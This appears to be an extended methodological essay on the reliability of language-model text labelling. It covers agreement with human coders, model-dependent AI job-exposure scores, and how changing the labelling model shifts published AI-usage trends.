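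Median accuracy was 85%, but in the median task only about a quarter of texts belonged to the category, so answering "no" every time would have been about 75% accurate. Recall (another name for sensitivity) and precision (the proportion of the model's positive labels that are correct) are more informative. In nine of the 27 tasks, at least one of these was below 0.5, so GPT-4 missed more than half the true cases, or most of the cases it reported were false, or both. Even within a single collection of political speeches, F1, which combines the two measures and has a maximum of 1, was 0.81 on one task and 0.26 on another.

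Recall was higher than precision in 20 of the tasks, with medians of 0.83 and 0.65. This inflates estimated shares, because the number of cases a model labels positive equals the true number multiplied by recall and divided by precision. At the median values, a true share of 20% would be estimated at about 26%.

Models can undercount as well as overcount. *Gaging LLMs' strengths and weaknesses in political content analysis* (Puschmann and Meyer, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Llama 3.3 on German news texts, chosen because the models could not have known the labels. When asked to find articles about a given issue, such as inflation or the war in Ukraine, the models were right about nearly every article they picked (a precision of 0.98 or 0.99), but they missed 16% to 20% of the relevant ones.

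Pangakis and Wolken suggest that GPT-4 did worse than in earlier studies because it could not have memorized the answers, though they are not certain. Their tasks were also more varied than those in most earlier work. GPT-4 is more than three years old, and a current model would very probably raise the median. Better models are less likely to help when the codebook is vague, which is also a problem for human coders.

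### When people disagree

When two careful people label a text differently, a model that agrees with one of them has not clearly made a mistake. Baranski and colleagues found that the models' majority label differed from the three assistants' majority label in 34% of cases where the assistants were split, but in only 4.3% of cases where they all agreed. They conclude that disagreement mostly reflects ambiguous messages.

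However, about 340 of the 730 disagreements between the models and the assistants were on cases where the assistants were unanimous. The models rarely disagreed with unanimous assistants, but most cases were unanimous, so these disagreements added up. In about 150 of them, all three models agreed with each other on the opposite answer. Different models tend to make the same mistakes, which is why adding more models to the vote improved the labels only slightly. The average kappa between models was 0.821, compared with 0.668 between two assistants.

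Even if human labels are the best standard available, a model can agree with them as often as a second person would and still be less accurate. Baranski and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation. If two assistants each label 90% of messages correctly and make their mistakes independently, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model that imitates the first assistant and reproduces 82% of that assistant's labels matches this agreement rate, but it is right only 75.6% of the time (0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18), because it adds its own errors to the ones it copies. When the simulated models met the standard for agreement, their labels still led to a different statistical conclusion from the assistant's in 36% of runs, nearly always because a real effect no longer showed up.

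Whether models imitate in this way is an open question, but researchers can push them towards it by rewriting a prompt until the model's labels match one team's, as Anthropic did with its classifiers for emotional conversations. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* that pursuing a closer match may lead a model to copy the coders' quirks. They propose separating the error due to ambiguity in the task from the error due to the model.

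Their method starts with reference labels, which they treat as correct. New human coders then label a small sample using the instructions the model received. If these coders depart from the reference labels at a rate $h$, and the model does so at a rate $m$, the part of the model's error that belongs to the task is

$$\text{task error} = \frac{h}{h + m} \times m$$

and the remainder belongs to the model. Xu and colleagues calculate this separately for near misses, one step away on an ordered scale, and for errors of two steps or more, which suggest that the rater has misunderstood the concept. They tried it on four education tasks, such as rating how far a teacher's reply builds on what a student said. GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5, and nearly all the improvement was in the model's part. The task's part changed by less than 1%, which they take as support for the method.

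The formula would produce much the same pattern whatever caused the errors, because it uses only the error rates of people and the model. Suppose people err 10% of the time and a model errs 40% of the time. The formula attributes 8 points of the model's error to the task and 32 to the model. If a better model errs 30% of the time, the split is 7.5 and 22.5, so the task's part hardly changes. When people and the model err equally often, the formula always attributes exactly half of the error to the task. If a model failed on texts that every person finds easy, the formula would still attribute some of its errors to ambiguity.

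Baranski and colleagues checked whether people and models have trouble with the same texts, which is more direct evidence than Xu and colleagues' estimates of human error. Those estimates also come from just two graduate students and, in the main results, 20 items per task. Xu and colleagues' distinction between near misses and large errors is still useful, because scoring a text 3 instead of 4 distorts an average much less than scoring it 1 instead of 5.

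### Checking labels without human labels

Human labels are expensive, and crowd workers may use language models to produce them. *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, cites an estimate that 33–46% of crowd workers use language models to do their tasks. Hansen proposes a check that needs no human labels, based on whether a label helps to rebuild the text it came from.

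In this method, a model reads a passage and labels it, say, "negative". The same model then writes many new passages from that label and a broad description of the original's topic, style and length. Another program converts the texts into lists of numbers and measures how similar the new passages are to the original. The label passes if the original is about as similar to the new passages as they are to one another.

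Hansen adds two conditions to stop a model from confirming its own errors. When the model labels passages it has written, it must return the label it started from at least 90% of the time. Passages written from different labels must also be clearly different from one another.

Hansen tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on five financial texts, including a bank's annual filing and a Reddit comment. All five passed when the choices were positive, neutral and negative. On a five-point scale two failed, because the model gave its own "mostly negative" passages that label only 7% of the time in one case and 5% in the other. Three failed when the question was whether the text was clear or vague. The check also caught the model wrongly labelling the bank filing as discussing investments.

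Hansen acknowledges that one kind of error would go undetected. A model might swap positive and negative both when labeling texts and when writing them on request, so that the two errors cancel out. Hansen considers this highly unlikely, which is surely true of a complete reversal.

A much more ordinary mistake, the one that worried Halterman and Keith, could also pass. Under CAMEO's rules, a rally in support of a leader is not a protest. Suppose a model ignores that rule and labels a report of such a rally "protest". If it also counts rallies as protests when writing, it may well write about rallies when asked for reports of protests, and label those reports "protest". It may write something quite different when asked for reports of anything else. The rebuilt text would resemble the original and both conditions would hold, yet the label would be wrong. Because the same model does the labelling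 and the writing, a misunderstanding of the codebook can affect both equally.

The check may also depend more on the topic than on the label, because the writing prompt includes the subject and style of the original. In Hansen's larger test, on 200 financial news sentences, the prompt includes the original sentence itself. The bank filing's "negative" label passed only narrowly, with a similarity of 0.623 against a threshold of 0.620. In the larger test, some labels that contradicted the human ones also passed. Hansen suggests that the model had noticed implications for share prices that people missed. That is plausible for some of the examples, but the check can't show whether the model's labels or the human ones were right.

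Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) take the opposite position in *Large Language Models*, arguing that researchers cannot assess a model's errors without a validation sample. They have the better argument on whether a label is correct. Hansen's check could still help a company that can't read its users' chats, because it can reveal a bad scale, one whose middle points the model cannot tell apart, without access to any conversations. But passing the check mostly shows that a model is consistent with itself.

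### Easy and hard categories

The labels match human judgement well when the evidence is in the text and the category has an everyday meaning, and less well when the task requires an inference about attitude or context. The table gives examples, with agreement corrected for chance.

| Task | Model with people | People with people | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a message contain a promise? | 0.87 | 0.80 | Baranski and colleagues |
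| Is a news text political? | 0.72–0.77 | 0.83 | Puschmann and Meyer |
| Does a news text support or oppose a climate policy or protest group? | 0.58–0.64 | 0.54–0.62 | Puschmann and Meyer |
| Do players discuss a deal that excludes the third? | 0.46 | 0.54 | Baranski and colleagues |
| The same, with the shorthand explained to the models | 0.76 | 0.54 | Baranski and colleagues |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because Puschmann and Meyer tested the models on "political" only where all five coders had agreed, and on stance against the coders' majority vote, which is more consistent than any single coder's labels. Both choices make the models look better. Even so, the best model got 24% of the texts wrong on stance. Pangakis and Wolken also found that GPT-4 did well on tasks close to summarising, and badly when it had to distinguish between national, racial and religious identities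 or infer something from the context of a conversation.

None of these studies tested the categories that matter most in monitoring AI's effects, so their results apply only by analogy. Labelling whether a chat is about work, or what its topic is, resembles the easier tasks. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study of donated ChatGPT histories is consistent with this, since agreement was much higher on the purpose of a conversation than on whether the user was "Expressing".

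Autonomy seems harder to label because Anthropic's five-point score combines an abstract idea with a graded scale. Neighbouring scores will often be interchangeable, so a comparison between groups of tasks may be reliable, but the share of conversations scoring exactly 4 would mean little.

Success labels are harder to check against human judgement, because OpenAI's human coders agreed so little about the quality of an exchange. Hansen's check wouldn't catch wrong answers that leave no trace in the transcript. Claude could write a convincing conversation in which the code seems to work and label it a success, while the code in the original conversation might have failed.

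Dependence is probably the hardest to label. It is a pattern in a person's life over weeks or months, but a rater who sees one conversation has to infer it from tone and context, and GPT-4 did badly at that kind of inference. A heavy user with a full life and a lonely user who has stopped calling friends could send identical messages. Human raters reading the same chats would have the same difficulty, so a high kappa between them and the model would not show that either had measured dependence.

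## How much do job exposure scores depend on the model that rates them?

An exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could speed up. Researchers usually build one by having a language model rate each of the occupation's tasks and then averaging the ratings. A model rating a task has much less evidence than one reading a chat transcript, which shows at least something of what the user was doing. It gets a one-sentence description from O*NET, perhaps about changing existing software to fix errors. From that it has to estimate how much time a technology like itself could save, and there is no record of the right answer to check the estimate against.

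According to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, the vast majority of headline-making studies about AI and jobs use the same set of exposure scores, which researchers at OpenAI produced with GPT-4.

### The 2023 rubric

That set comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). For each task, a rater decides whether access to a language model would cut the time a worker needs by at least 50% without lowering quality. If it would not, the label is E0, no exposure. The label is E1, direct exposure, if a language model alone would be enough, for instance through a chat window. It is E2 if the saving would also take extra software built around the model, such as a tool that searches a company's own files. E3 covers tasks that depend on handling images, and researchers usually treat it like E2.

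An E1 task then counts as 1, an E2 task as 0.5 and an E0 task as 0. In its simplest form, an occupation's score is the average over its $n$ tasks:

$$\text{exposure} = \frac{n_{E1} + 0.5 \times n_{E2}}{n}$$

The half weight is a convention that assumes firms will adopt roughly half of the extra software that is technically possible. A weight of 0 would count only what a chatbot can do by itself, and a weight of 1 would assume that firms adopt all the extra software.

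An exposure score measures the share of an occupation's tasks for which AI's time savings would reach a threshold, not the share of working time that AI would save. If AI cut the time for every task by 40%, the occupation would score 0 because no task reaches the threshold, yet its workers would save 40% of their time. If all the tasks took equally long, and AI halved the time for half of them and did nothing for the rest, the occupation would score 0.5, but its workers would save a quarter of their time.

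The best-known result, from Eloundou and colleagues (2023), is that 80% of US workers have at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% have at least half. They warned that their analysis would largely be invalid if a list of tasks is a poor description of how people do their jobs. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Exposure Scores* that later users tend to drop this warning.

### One occupation, rated three ways

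O*NET lists 17 tasks for software developers, according to *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026). They include working out what users need and whether a design is feasible, directing testing and documentation, and modifying existing software. In a hypothetical case where a rater labels eight of the tasks E1, six E2 and three E0, the score is (8 + 0.5 × 6) / 17, or about 0.65.

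Another rater might reason that a chatbot can't halve the time it takes to modify a large program without access to the company's code. If that moves four tasks from E1 to E2, the score is (4 + 0.5 × 10) / 17, or 0.53. A stricter rater might agree and also doubt that any software could halve the time developers spend consulting colleagues and supervising others' work. If that moves three tasks from E2 to E0, the score falls to (4 + 0.5 × 7) / 17, or 0.44.

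All of these readings are reasonable, but a report that counts an occupation as highly exposed when it scores above 0.5 would include software developers under two of the raters and exclude them under the third. If the raters differed in strictness by the same amount for every occupation, all three would still rank the occupations in the same order.

### The same tasks with newer models

In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Yin, Vu and Persico had three newer models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5) rate identical task descriptions using the 2023 rubric. The highest mean exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) reports that the means in their study ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 and that pairs of models agreed on 57% to 73% of task labels.

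These two ranges imply that the disagreement was far from random. Each task can change a mean by at most that task's share of the total, so the raters with the lowest and highest means (0.14 and 0.51) must have labelled at least 37% of tasks differently. No pair disagreed on more than 43%. If every task counts equally, the generally stricter rater can have given the higher score on at most about four tasks in a hundred. Because the stricter rater gave the lower score on almost all the tasks where the two differed, rating more tasks would not have closed the gap.

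The Financial Times reports that GPT-4 rated economists 10% exposed, GPT-5 just over 50%, and Claude 80%. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that Claude rated accountants highly exposed while Gemini rated them much lower, and that the models split similarly over advertising managers and chief executives. Lund and colleagues note that the models differed most over supervisors and over jobs that mix mental and physical work.

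Part of the rise since GPT-4 may reflect real progress in AI, since models have improved and the newer ones learned from text that describes what AI can now do. But progress can't explain why Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, both from 2025, disagree so much. The Financial Times suggests that they interpret the question differently, since Claude rated managers from chief executives to factory supervisors as highly exposed and Gemini rated the same jobs very low. The rubric allows different interpretations. For example, a supervisor's task might be "direct the work of staff", and a rater can picture either writing emails and rotas, which a chatbot does quickly, or talking with staff, which a chatbot doesn't do.

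Accounts of the study also differ over what the 14% and 51% measure. Northwestern describes them as the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect, while Yin, in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), describes them as the share of occupations with "high direct exposure". Northwestern reports that the share of occupations at high risk is 3% under one model and 51% under another. Anyone who repeats these numbers needs to check which measure they refer to, because a mean and a share above a cut-off can change by very different amounts when the model changes.

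Yin and colleagues then used each model's scores to estimate how AI has affected employment. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in employment among more exposed workers or places with the change among less exposed ones. For individuals, the size of the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold depending on which model rated the jobs. Some of that variation may only reflect differences in scale, because if one model gave every job half the score that another did, the estimated effect per point of exposure would double.

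A change of units can't reverse a sign, however, and the county-level estimates went from significantly negative to positive but insignificant. The raters must therefore also disagree about how exposed counties are relative to one another. Yin's IZA article says that under one model higher exposure "predicted employment gains", which is too strong for the county result because an insignificant estimate shows no clear effect either way.

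### Rankings hold up better than levels

Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) examined the same problem in Britain in *Nine Raters, One Index*, which they have since updated with newer models. They used the Skills and Employment Surveys, in which workers say how important each of 44 activities is in their job, from carrying heavy objects to writing long documents. Nine models (three from Google, five from OpenAI, and GLM 5.2, a Chinese model) rated each activity for each of 25 broad occupational groups, or 1,100 combinations in all. A worker's score is the average rating across the 44 activities, weighted by the importance the worker gives each one.

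Henseke and colleagues lowered the 2023 rubric's threshold from a 50% time saving to 25%, and had each model spread probabilities over the four labels instead of choosing one. An activity like "analysing complex problems" covers many smaller tasks, some of which AI can speed up and some of which it can't, so a single label would hide the mixture.

The nine models mostly agreed on how to rank the 1,100 combinations, with rank correlations between pairs of models from 0.74 to 0.92. But the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38% depending on the model, even though the prompt, activities and survey weights were the same.

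Mean exposure ranged from 0.29 to 0.46, varying much less than the share of jobs scoring above 0.5. The share varies more because most jobs have similar scores, many of them near the cut-off. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 2% of jobs would score above 0.5 with a mean of 0.30, and 31% with a mean of 0.45. A rater that scores every job slightly higher can therefore produce a much larger headline figure. Changing the definition has the same effect. When Henseke and colleagues raised the threshold from 25% to 50% of task time, the share of jobs above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, while the ordering of workers hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.91).

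The stable order is also fairly coarse. All nine models put physical strength and stamina last among the 44 activities, and all nine ranked professional and clerical jobs well above manual ones. They agreed less at the top of the list. Media professionals came first among 78 occupations under one model and fifteenth under another, partly because the survey included few of them. The scores are much less useful for choosing between two office careers than for comparing office work with construction. The panel also included no Claude model, and Claude gave the highest scores in Yin and colleagues' study, so the spread between leading models may be wider than these results show.

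Northwestern's article quotes Yin as saying that the models' rankings "barely correlate", which seems inconsistent with correlations of 0.74 to 0.92. The rubric probably explains much of the difference. When Henseke and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro use the original 2023 rubric, its ranking correlated at only 0.57 with the same model's ranking under their own prompt. The 2023 rubric has only three possible values, which creates many ties and automatically lowers a rank correlation. A model using it must also choose one label for a borderline task, so a small difference in judgment can change the label, while a model reporting probabilities might only move from 0.45 to 0.55. Henseke and colleagues' activities also include several that are easy to rank because they are obviously physical.

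Studies with other rubrics have found closer agreement between models, which suggests that a well-designed question can make the choice of model matter much less. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* scores tasks by how feasible it would be to train AI on them through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts. Gemini 3.8 Flash's scores for occupations correlated at 0.971 with those of GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.965 with those of GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 still gave higher scores, with a mean of 33.1 compared with about 29 for the other two. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of Chinese job adverts, had fourteen models score occupations on several dimensions. The reliability of a single model's scores (the intraclass correlation) was 0.81 for exposure to language models but 0.57 for "human complementarity", the dimension on which the models agreed least.

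### Why averaging cannot remove a shared bias

Henseke and colleagues describe the errors in a rating with a simple model. For an activity in an occupation, $c$, the rating from model $r$ is

$$G_c(r) = G_c^* + b_c + \delta_c(r) + u_c(r)$$

Here $G_c^*$ is the true exposure, and $b_c$ is a bias that all the models share. The term $\delta_c(r)$ is a systematic deviation specific to one model, its vendor or its generation, such as a general tendency to give high scores. The last term, $u_c(r)$, is the remaining noise when a particular model rates a particular activity, including the randomness in generating an answer.

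The average over $m$ models is

$$\bar{G}_c = G_c^* + b_c + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r}\delta_c(r) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r}u_c(r)$$

Averaging over more models reduces the noise, and also the models' own deviations as long as the panel covers different vendors and generations. Different generations of Google's models disagreed about as much as models from different companies. Averaging does not reduce $b_c$, because it is the same in every rating.

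Suppose that every model was trained on a lot of text praising AI's talent for problem solving, and rates problem solving 0.2 too high for professional jobs. The models would then agree that these jobs are more exposed than they are, no matter how many models were used. Turning scores into ranks would not remove this bias, because it raises some jobs above others. Ranking would only remove a bias that raised every rating equally.

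Agreement statistics can't reveal a bias that all the models share. In Henseke and colleagues' panel, 75% of the variation in ratings was between activities and occupations, and the rest came from differences between raters. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of nine raters as (9 × 0.75) / (1 + 8 × 0.75), or 0.96. But the 75% includes any shared bias. If every model rates problem solving too high, the error is indistinguishable from a real difference between problem solving and other activities.

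Detecting $b_c$ requires evidence that doesn't come from language models, such as human ratings. Eloundou and colleagues published separate scores from human raters and GPT-4. The British index correlates almost equally with both, at 0.758 and 0.753, which suggests that it doesn't merely reflect a bias peculiar to language models. But people may have the same biases as the models, since the models learned them from human writing. Human ratings are also not a precise standard, since GPT-4 matched the human raters on only 66% of work activities in the 2023 study.

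The shared error could also lie in what the scores measure. In a note in the MPRA archive of economics papers, Rai argues that GPT-4's exposure scores largely relabel how much thinking a job involves. If so, a fall in employment in exposed jobs may reflect a fall in office work generally, whatever the cause. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, average five sets of projections to give people clearer advice. Averaging should reduce errors peculiar to one method, but Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, warns that measures built on O*NET are not wholly independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

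### Pooling nine results into one

Because no single model is the right one, Henseke and colleagues ran each analysis nine times, once with each model's scores, and reported all nine results. They also combined the results using a formula Donald Rubin devised for surveys with missing answers. Statisticians fill in the missing answers several times, and the formula accounts for how much the results differ.

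Call the estimate from rater $r$ $\hat\beta_r$, its standard error $s_r$ and the average of the $m$ estimates $\bar\beta$. The calculation uses the average sampling variance, $W$, and the variance between the raters' estimates, $B$:

$$W = \frac{1}{m}\sum_r s_r^2 \qquad B = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_r(\hat\beta_r - \bar\beta)^2 \qquad T = W + \left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)B$$

The square root of $T$ is the standard error of the pooled estimate. If all the raters lead to the same result, $B$ is zero and this is the ordinary standard error, but it grows if their results differ. The $1/m$ term accounts for $\bar\beta$ being an average of only a few estimates.

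Henseke and colleagues applied this to pay and job adverts. For pay, they used data on 279,709 employees from the UK Labour Force Survey and tested whether the pay gap between more and less exposed occupations had changed since 2022. For job adverts, they used official counts of new online postings by occupation and area. To use ranks, they compared occupations one interquartile range apart, the distance from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure.

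The advert figures in the table come from the version of the analysis that accounts for how easily people in each occupation can work from home. The two variance rows are calculated from Henseke and colleagues' rounded estimates.

| | Pay | New job adverts |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled estimate (log points) | −0.020 | +0.094 |
| Lowest and highest of the nine | −0.023 and −0.018 | −0.015 and +0.167 |
| Sampling variance, $W$ | 0.000049 | 0.000088 |
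| Rater variance, $(1 + 1/9)B$ | 0.0000025 | 0.0047 |
| Pooled standard error | 0.007 | 0.069 |
| Raters' share of $T$ | 5% | 98% |

The pay result hardly depends on the model. Relative pay in more exposed occupations was about 2% lower after 2022, and all nine estimates are negative and significant. The advert result depends heavily on the model. Seven models give a significant positive estimate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o give estimates close to zero. A researcher using GPT-5.5's ratings would have reported about 18% more adverts in the more exposed occupations, while one using GPT-4o's would have reported no relationship. The standard errors are all about 0.01, so either result would have looked precise.

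Before accounting for home working, Henseke and colleagues found that adverts fell in exposed occupations whichever of the nine models' scores they used. Exposure and the ability to work from home correlate at 0.82 across occupations, so they share about two-thirds of their variation, and the adjusted analysis has to rely on the remaining third. Raters agree that office jobs are more exposed than manual ones, but that broad contrast is most of what the adjustment removes. The remaining variation comes mainly from finer distinctions on which the raters disagree.

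A high rater share of the variance does not always mean that a finding is fragile. In the unadjusted advert analysis, the share was 92%, yet all nine models agreed on the direction. Sampling error was tiny because the data covered more than a million combinations of occupation, area and quarter, so even modest differences between raters made up most of the variance. The range of the nine estimates is more informative than the share, or than the pooled figure alone.

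Henseke and colleagues interpret the pooled standard error cautiously. Rubin's formula assumes that the estimates come from a proper statistical procedure, but researchers picked these nine models, so they are not a random sample. The pooled standard error summarises disagreement within this panel. It doesn't cover models outside the panel, and it can't include the bias that the nine models share, because that bias doesn't affect the between-model variance $B$.

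Agreement among raters also doesn't show that AI caused the change. Henseke and colleagues point out that the pay gap was already narrowing before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in American data, where unemployment risk in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022. The pattern held under several alternative exposure scores, including one built from Claude use. The paper compares broad groups, with scores from 0.069 for construction to 0.741 for computing and mathematics, and few raters would reverse a gap that wide.

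### Do the scores match what workers do?

The rubric defines exposure as potential time saved, which neither surveys nor usage records measure directly. A person may use AI for a task without saving much time, and a firm may ban AI for tasks where it could halve the time needed. Adoption is still a useful check, because exposure scores unrelated to it would be hard to defend.

In the British survey, workers reported whether they used software with artificial intelligence. Between late 2023 and the first half of 2024, predicted use rose from 31% to 47% in the most exposed fifth of jobs but did not rise in the least exposed fifth, remaining below 10%. For a randomly chosen pair of workers, one who uses AI and one who doesn't, the index gives the user the higher score about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Within broad occupational classes, workers one interquartile range higher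 in exposure were about 23 percentage points more likely to report using AI. This difference falls to 15 points among workers with similar use of other digital tools, so the index partly captures computer-based work.

Errors in the workers' reports and in the models' scores may not be independent. A worker who has read that AI is good at analysis may be quicker to describe an analysis program as AI, and the models may have learned the same thing from the same articles. Henseke and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the scores look more accurate than they are, and that they can't tell from their data by how much. However, they found no clear relationship between exposure and the use of automated machinery, as one would expect if the index measures something specific to software.

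Records of AI use avoid the problem of self-reporting. Henseke and colleagues matched 630 published clusters of Claude conversations to the 44 activities. Within each occupation, activities one interquartile range higher in exposure were about half an interquartile range higher in Claude traffic, and the relationship was significant under all nine raters. It was weaker but still present when a simpler program did the matching by comparing wording. However, newer models may have learned from published accounts of AI use which tasks people bring to chatbots. In one of six comparisons between an older and a newer model, the ratings had moved towards the tasks with the most Claude traffic.

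The 2023 scores also help predict which tasks people bring to Claude. According to Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), tasks rated 1 account for 68% of Claude use and tasks rated 0 for 3%. Steele and Cruz estimate that about 44% of tasks are rated below 0.5, so people bring unexposed tasks to Claude far less often than their number would suggest. The scores are worse at predicting which exposed tasks people do with AI. Wan and colleagues had GPT-5-mini simulate workers using a chatbot and estimated the time saved at each step. Of the tasks for which they predicted substantial savings, 79% had low Claude use.

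Anthropic's report also introduces a measure of "observed" exposure, which still depends on task ratings. As Steele and Cruz explain, a task scores 0 if it makes up less than 0.0025% of Claude traffic or if its 2023 rating is below 0.5. Otherwise it scores 0.5 plus half the share of its conversations that count as automated. Across occupations the average is 0.08 and the highest is 0.73. The measure is useful for tracking adoption, but it can't reveal the rubric's mistakes about tasks rated 0, because the formula gives those tasks a 0 however much people use Claude for them. The automated share also depends on labels that Claude assigned.

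Anthropic's 2026 survey of people whose chats it could analyse has more detail on individuals than any of these sources. But everyone in it already uses Claude, so it can't show whether people in low-scoring jobs are avoiding AI.

Usage logs reflect who chooses a product as well as what AI can do. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) repeats an analysis of employment after ChatGPT, changing only the platform that supplied the usage data. The estimated effect changed by a factor of 1.9, and data from one company's consumer and business channels gave effects with opposite signs. The Financial Times reports that, of the four sets of ratings Yin and her colleagues compared, GPT-4's, the oldest, match measured use best. It suggests that the newer models' ratings may be ahead of current use. That comparison also depends on the logs, since a company's consumer traffic and its business traffic could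 match different models' ratings best.

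## What happens to a trend when the labelling model is replaced?

The exposure studies could compare models directly because every model rated the same task descriptions. In a series that follows AI use over time, the conversations differ from one report to the next, and often the labelling model changes too.

In January 2026 Anthropic reported that, between August and November 2025, augmentation on its consumer app rose by 5 percentage points to 52% of conversations, while automation fell by 4 points to 45%. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as file creation and persistent memory, may have encouraged more collaborative use. It had also replaced its labelling model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Sonnet 4.5 between the two samples. Anthropic mentions this in a footnote, where it describes the effects of such changes as "modest".

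A published share like this could change for at least three reasons, and the figure combines their effects. People may be using Claude differently. The sample may cover different users, products or times of year. Or the new model may label the same conversations differently, which is called annotator drift.

When Sonnet 4 replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the labelling model for the August figures, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) ran both models on the August sample for *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. Sonnet 4 classed 49% of conversations as automated, and 3.7 Sonnet classed 45%. That four-point gap is as large as the whole fall in automation that Anthropic reported three months later. It comes from a different pair of models, so it doesn't show how far Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 disagree.

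The gap also affects the September report's best-known finding, that automation had overtaken augmentation for the first time. When Sonnet 4 did the labelling, automation led by 49% to 47%. When 3.7 Sonnet did it, automation's share was 45%, and augmentation and unmatched conversations together made up the other 55%. Automation would have led only if more than 10% of conversations were unmatched, and under Sonnet 4 the unmatched share was 3.9%. So the crossover almost certainly depended on which model did the labelling.

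The first replacement came earlier still, when *Insights from Claude 3.7 Sonnet* (Anthropic, 2025) used that model wherever the original study had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the newer model scored better on the company's internal accuracy tests. The first four reports therefore used four different labelling models.

| Sample | Labelling model | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% |
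| February to March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | at most 43% |
| August 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45% |
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% |

Anthropic reported only the augmented share for the second sample, 57%, so automation made up at most 43%. The main texts of the two later reports in 2026 do not name the labelling model.

### Splitting the change in two

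Write $S_m(t)$ for the share that model $m$ finds in the sample from period $t$. When the old model labels the first sample and the new model labels the second, the published change splits exactly into two parts:

$$S_{new}(2) - S_{old}(1) = \big[S_{new}(2) - S_{new}(1)\big] + \big[S_{new}(1) - S_{old}(1)\big]$$

The first bracket is the change measured by the new model alone. The second is the gap between the two models on the old sample, which is entirely drift because both models label the same conversations. The publisher already has two of the three numbers and can get the third, $S_{new}(1)$, by having the new model relabel the old sample.

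Suppose, with invented numbers, that a published share rises from 40% to 46% when the labelling model changes. The rise could have very different meanings, depending on what the new model finds in the old sample:

| New model on the old sample (invented) | Change under the new model | Gap between the models |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +6 points | 0 |
| 45% | +1 point | +5 points |
| 49% | −3 points | +9 points |

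In the last row automation actually fell while the published series rose. A bigger sample would not help to tell the rows apart.

Appel and colleagues made the same split the other way round, using the old model to label the new sample. If the automated share in March 2025 was 43%, the published rise to August was 6 points, of which 2 remain when 3.7 Sonnet labels both samples and 4 come from the change of model. If the March share was nearer 41%, the figure Anthropic later gave for January 2025, the published rise was 8 points, and half of it came from the change of model. Appel and colleagues were right that people were delegating more, but around half of the published increase, and possibly two-thirds, came from changing the labelling model.

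Checking whether automation really fell between August and November would require Sonnet 4.5's figure for the August sample. If that figure were 45%, automation had not changed, and if it were 49%, the whole fall was real. Anthropic doesn't give the figure where it describes the shift. It points out instead that the shift appeared across occupational groups, the same argument Appel and colleagues had used for the earlier rise. This rules out a change in the mix of tasks but not drift, because a new labelling model would label conversations from every occupation differently.

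Task labels can drift too. Appel and colleagues found that the share of conversations about creating new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6%, while the share about fixing errors fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. The tasks behind these totals include two variants of "modify existing software to correct errors". One rose from 2.5% to 3.8% and the other fell from 4.8% to 2.7%. Users can't have moved from one O*NET wording to the other, so the most likely cause is that the new model divided conversations differently between the near-duplicates. A single entry, "write new programs or modify existing programs", accounts for 3.4 of the 4.5 percentage points of growth in "creating" code, and it describes both kinds of work.

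Other changes in the same report are too large and too well timed to be drift. For example, the share of use devoted to searching electronic sources rose from 0.03% to 0.49% after Anthropic added web search.

### Different users, different season

Relabelling removes drift but not changes in the sample. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) compared a week in February with the November sample and found that coursework had dropped from 19% to 12% of conversations on the consumer app, while personal use had risen from 35% to 42%. School holidays caused part of the drop in coursework. According to a footnote in the report, coursework fell by 5 points in countries where schools were in session and by 12 in countries where most students were on a break. If the first group shows what would have happened without the holidays, the holidays account for about 2 of the 7 points.

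The February sample also coincided with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users. The newest users devote 44% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 38% for people who signed up a year earlier. An influx of newcomers therefore raises the personal share even if nobody changes their habits. Researchers studying how AI spreads through a population would count this as a real change, but those studying whether experience changes how people use AI need to compare users with similar experience.

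Anthropic has also changed which conversations it samples and how it classifies them. In its second report, it stopped filtering out conversations with no link to an occupation, which it says made little difference. In the March 2026 report, it switched from the 2010 O*NET occupation codes to the 2019 version. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, splits a job into many small requests, and the pipeline labels each as a separate task. A later report describes a switch to continuous sampling, which should at least reduce the influence of any single week.

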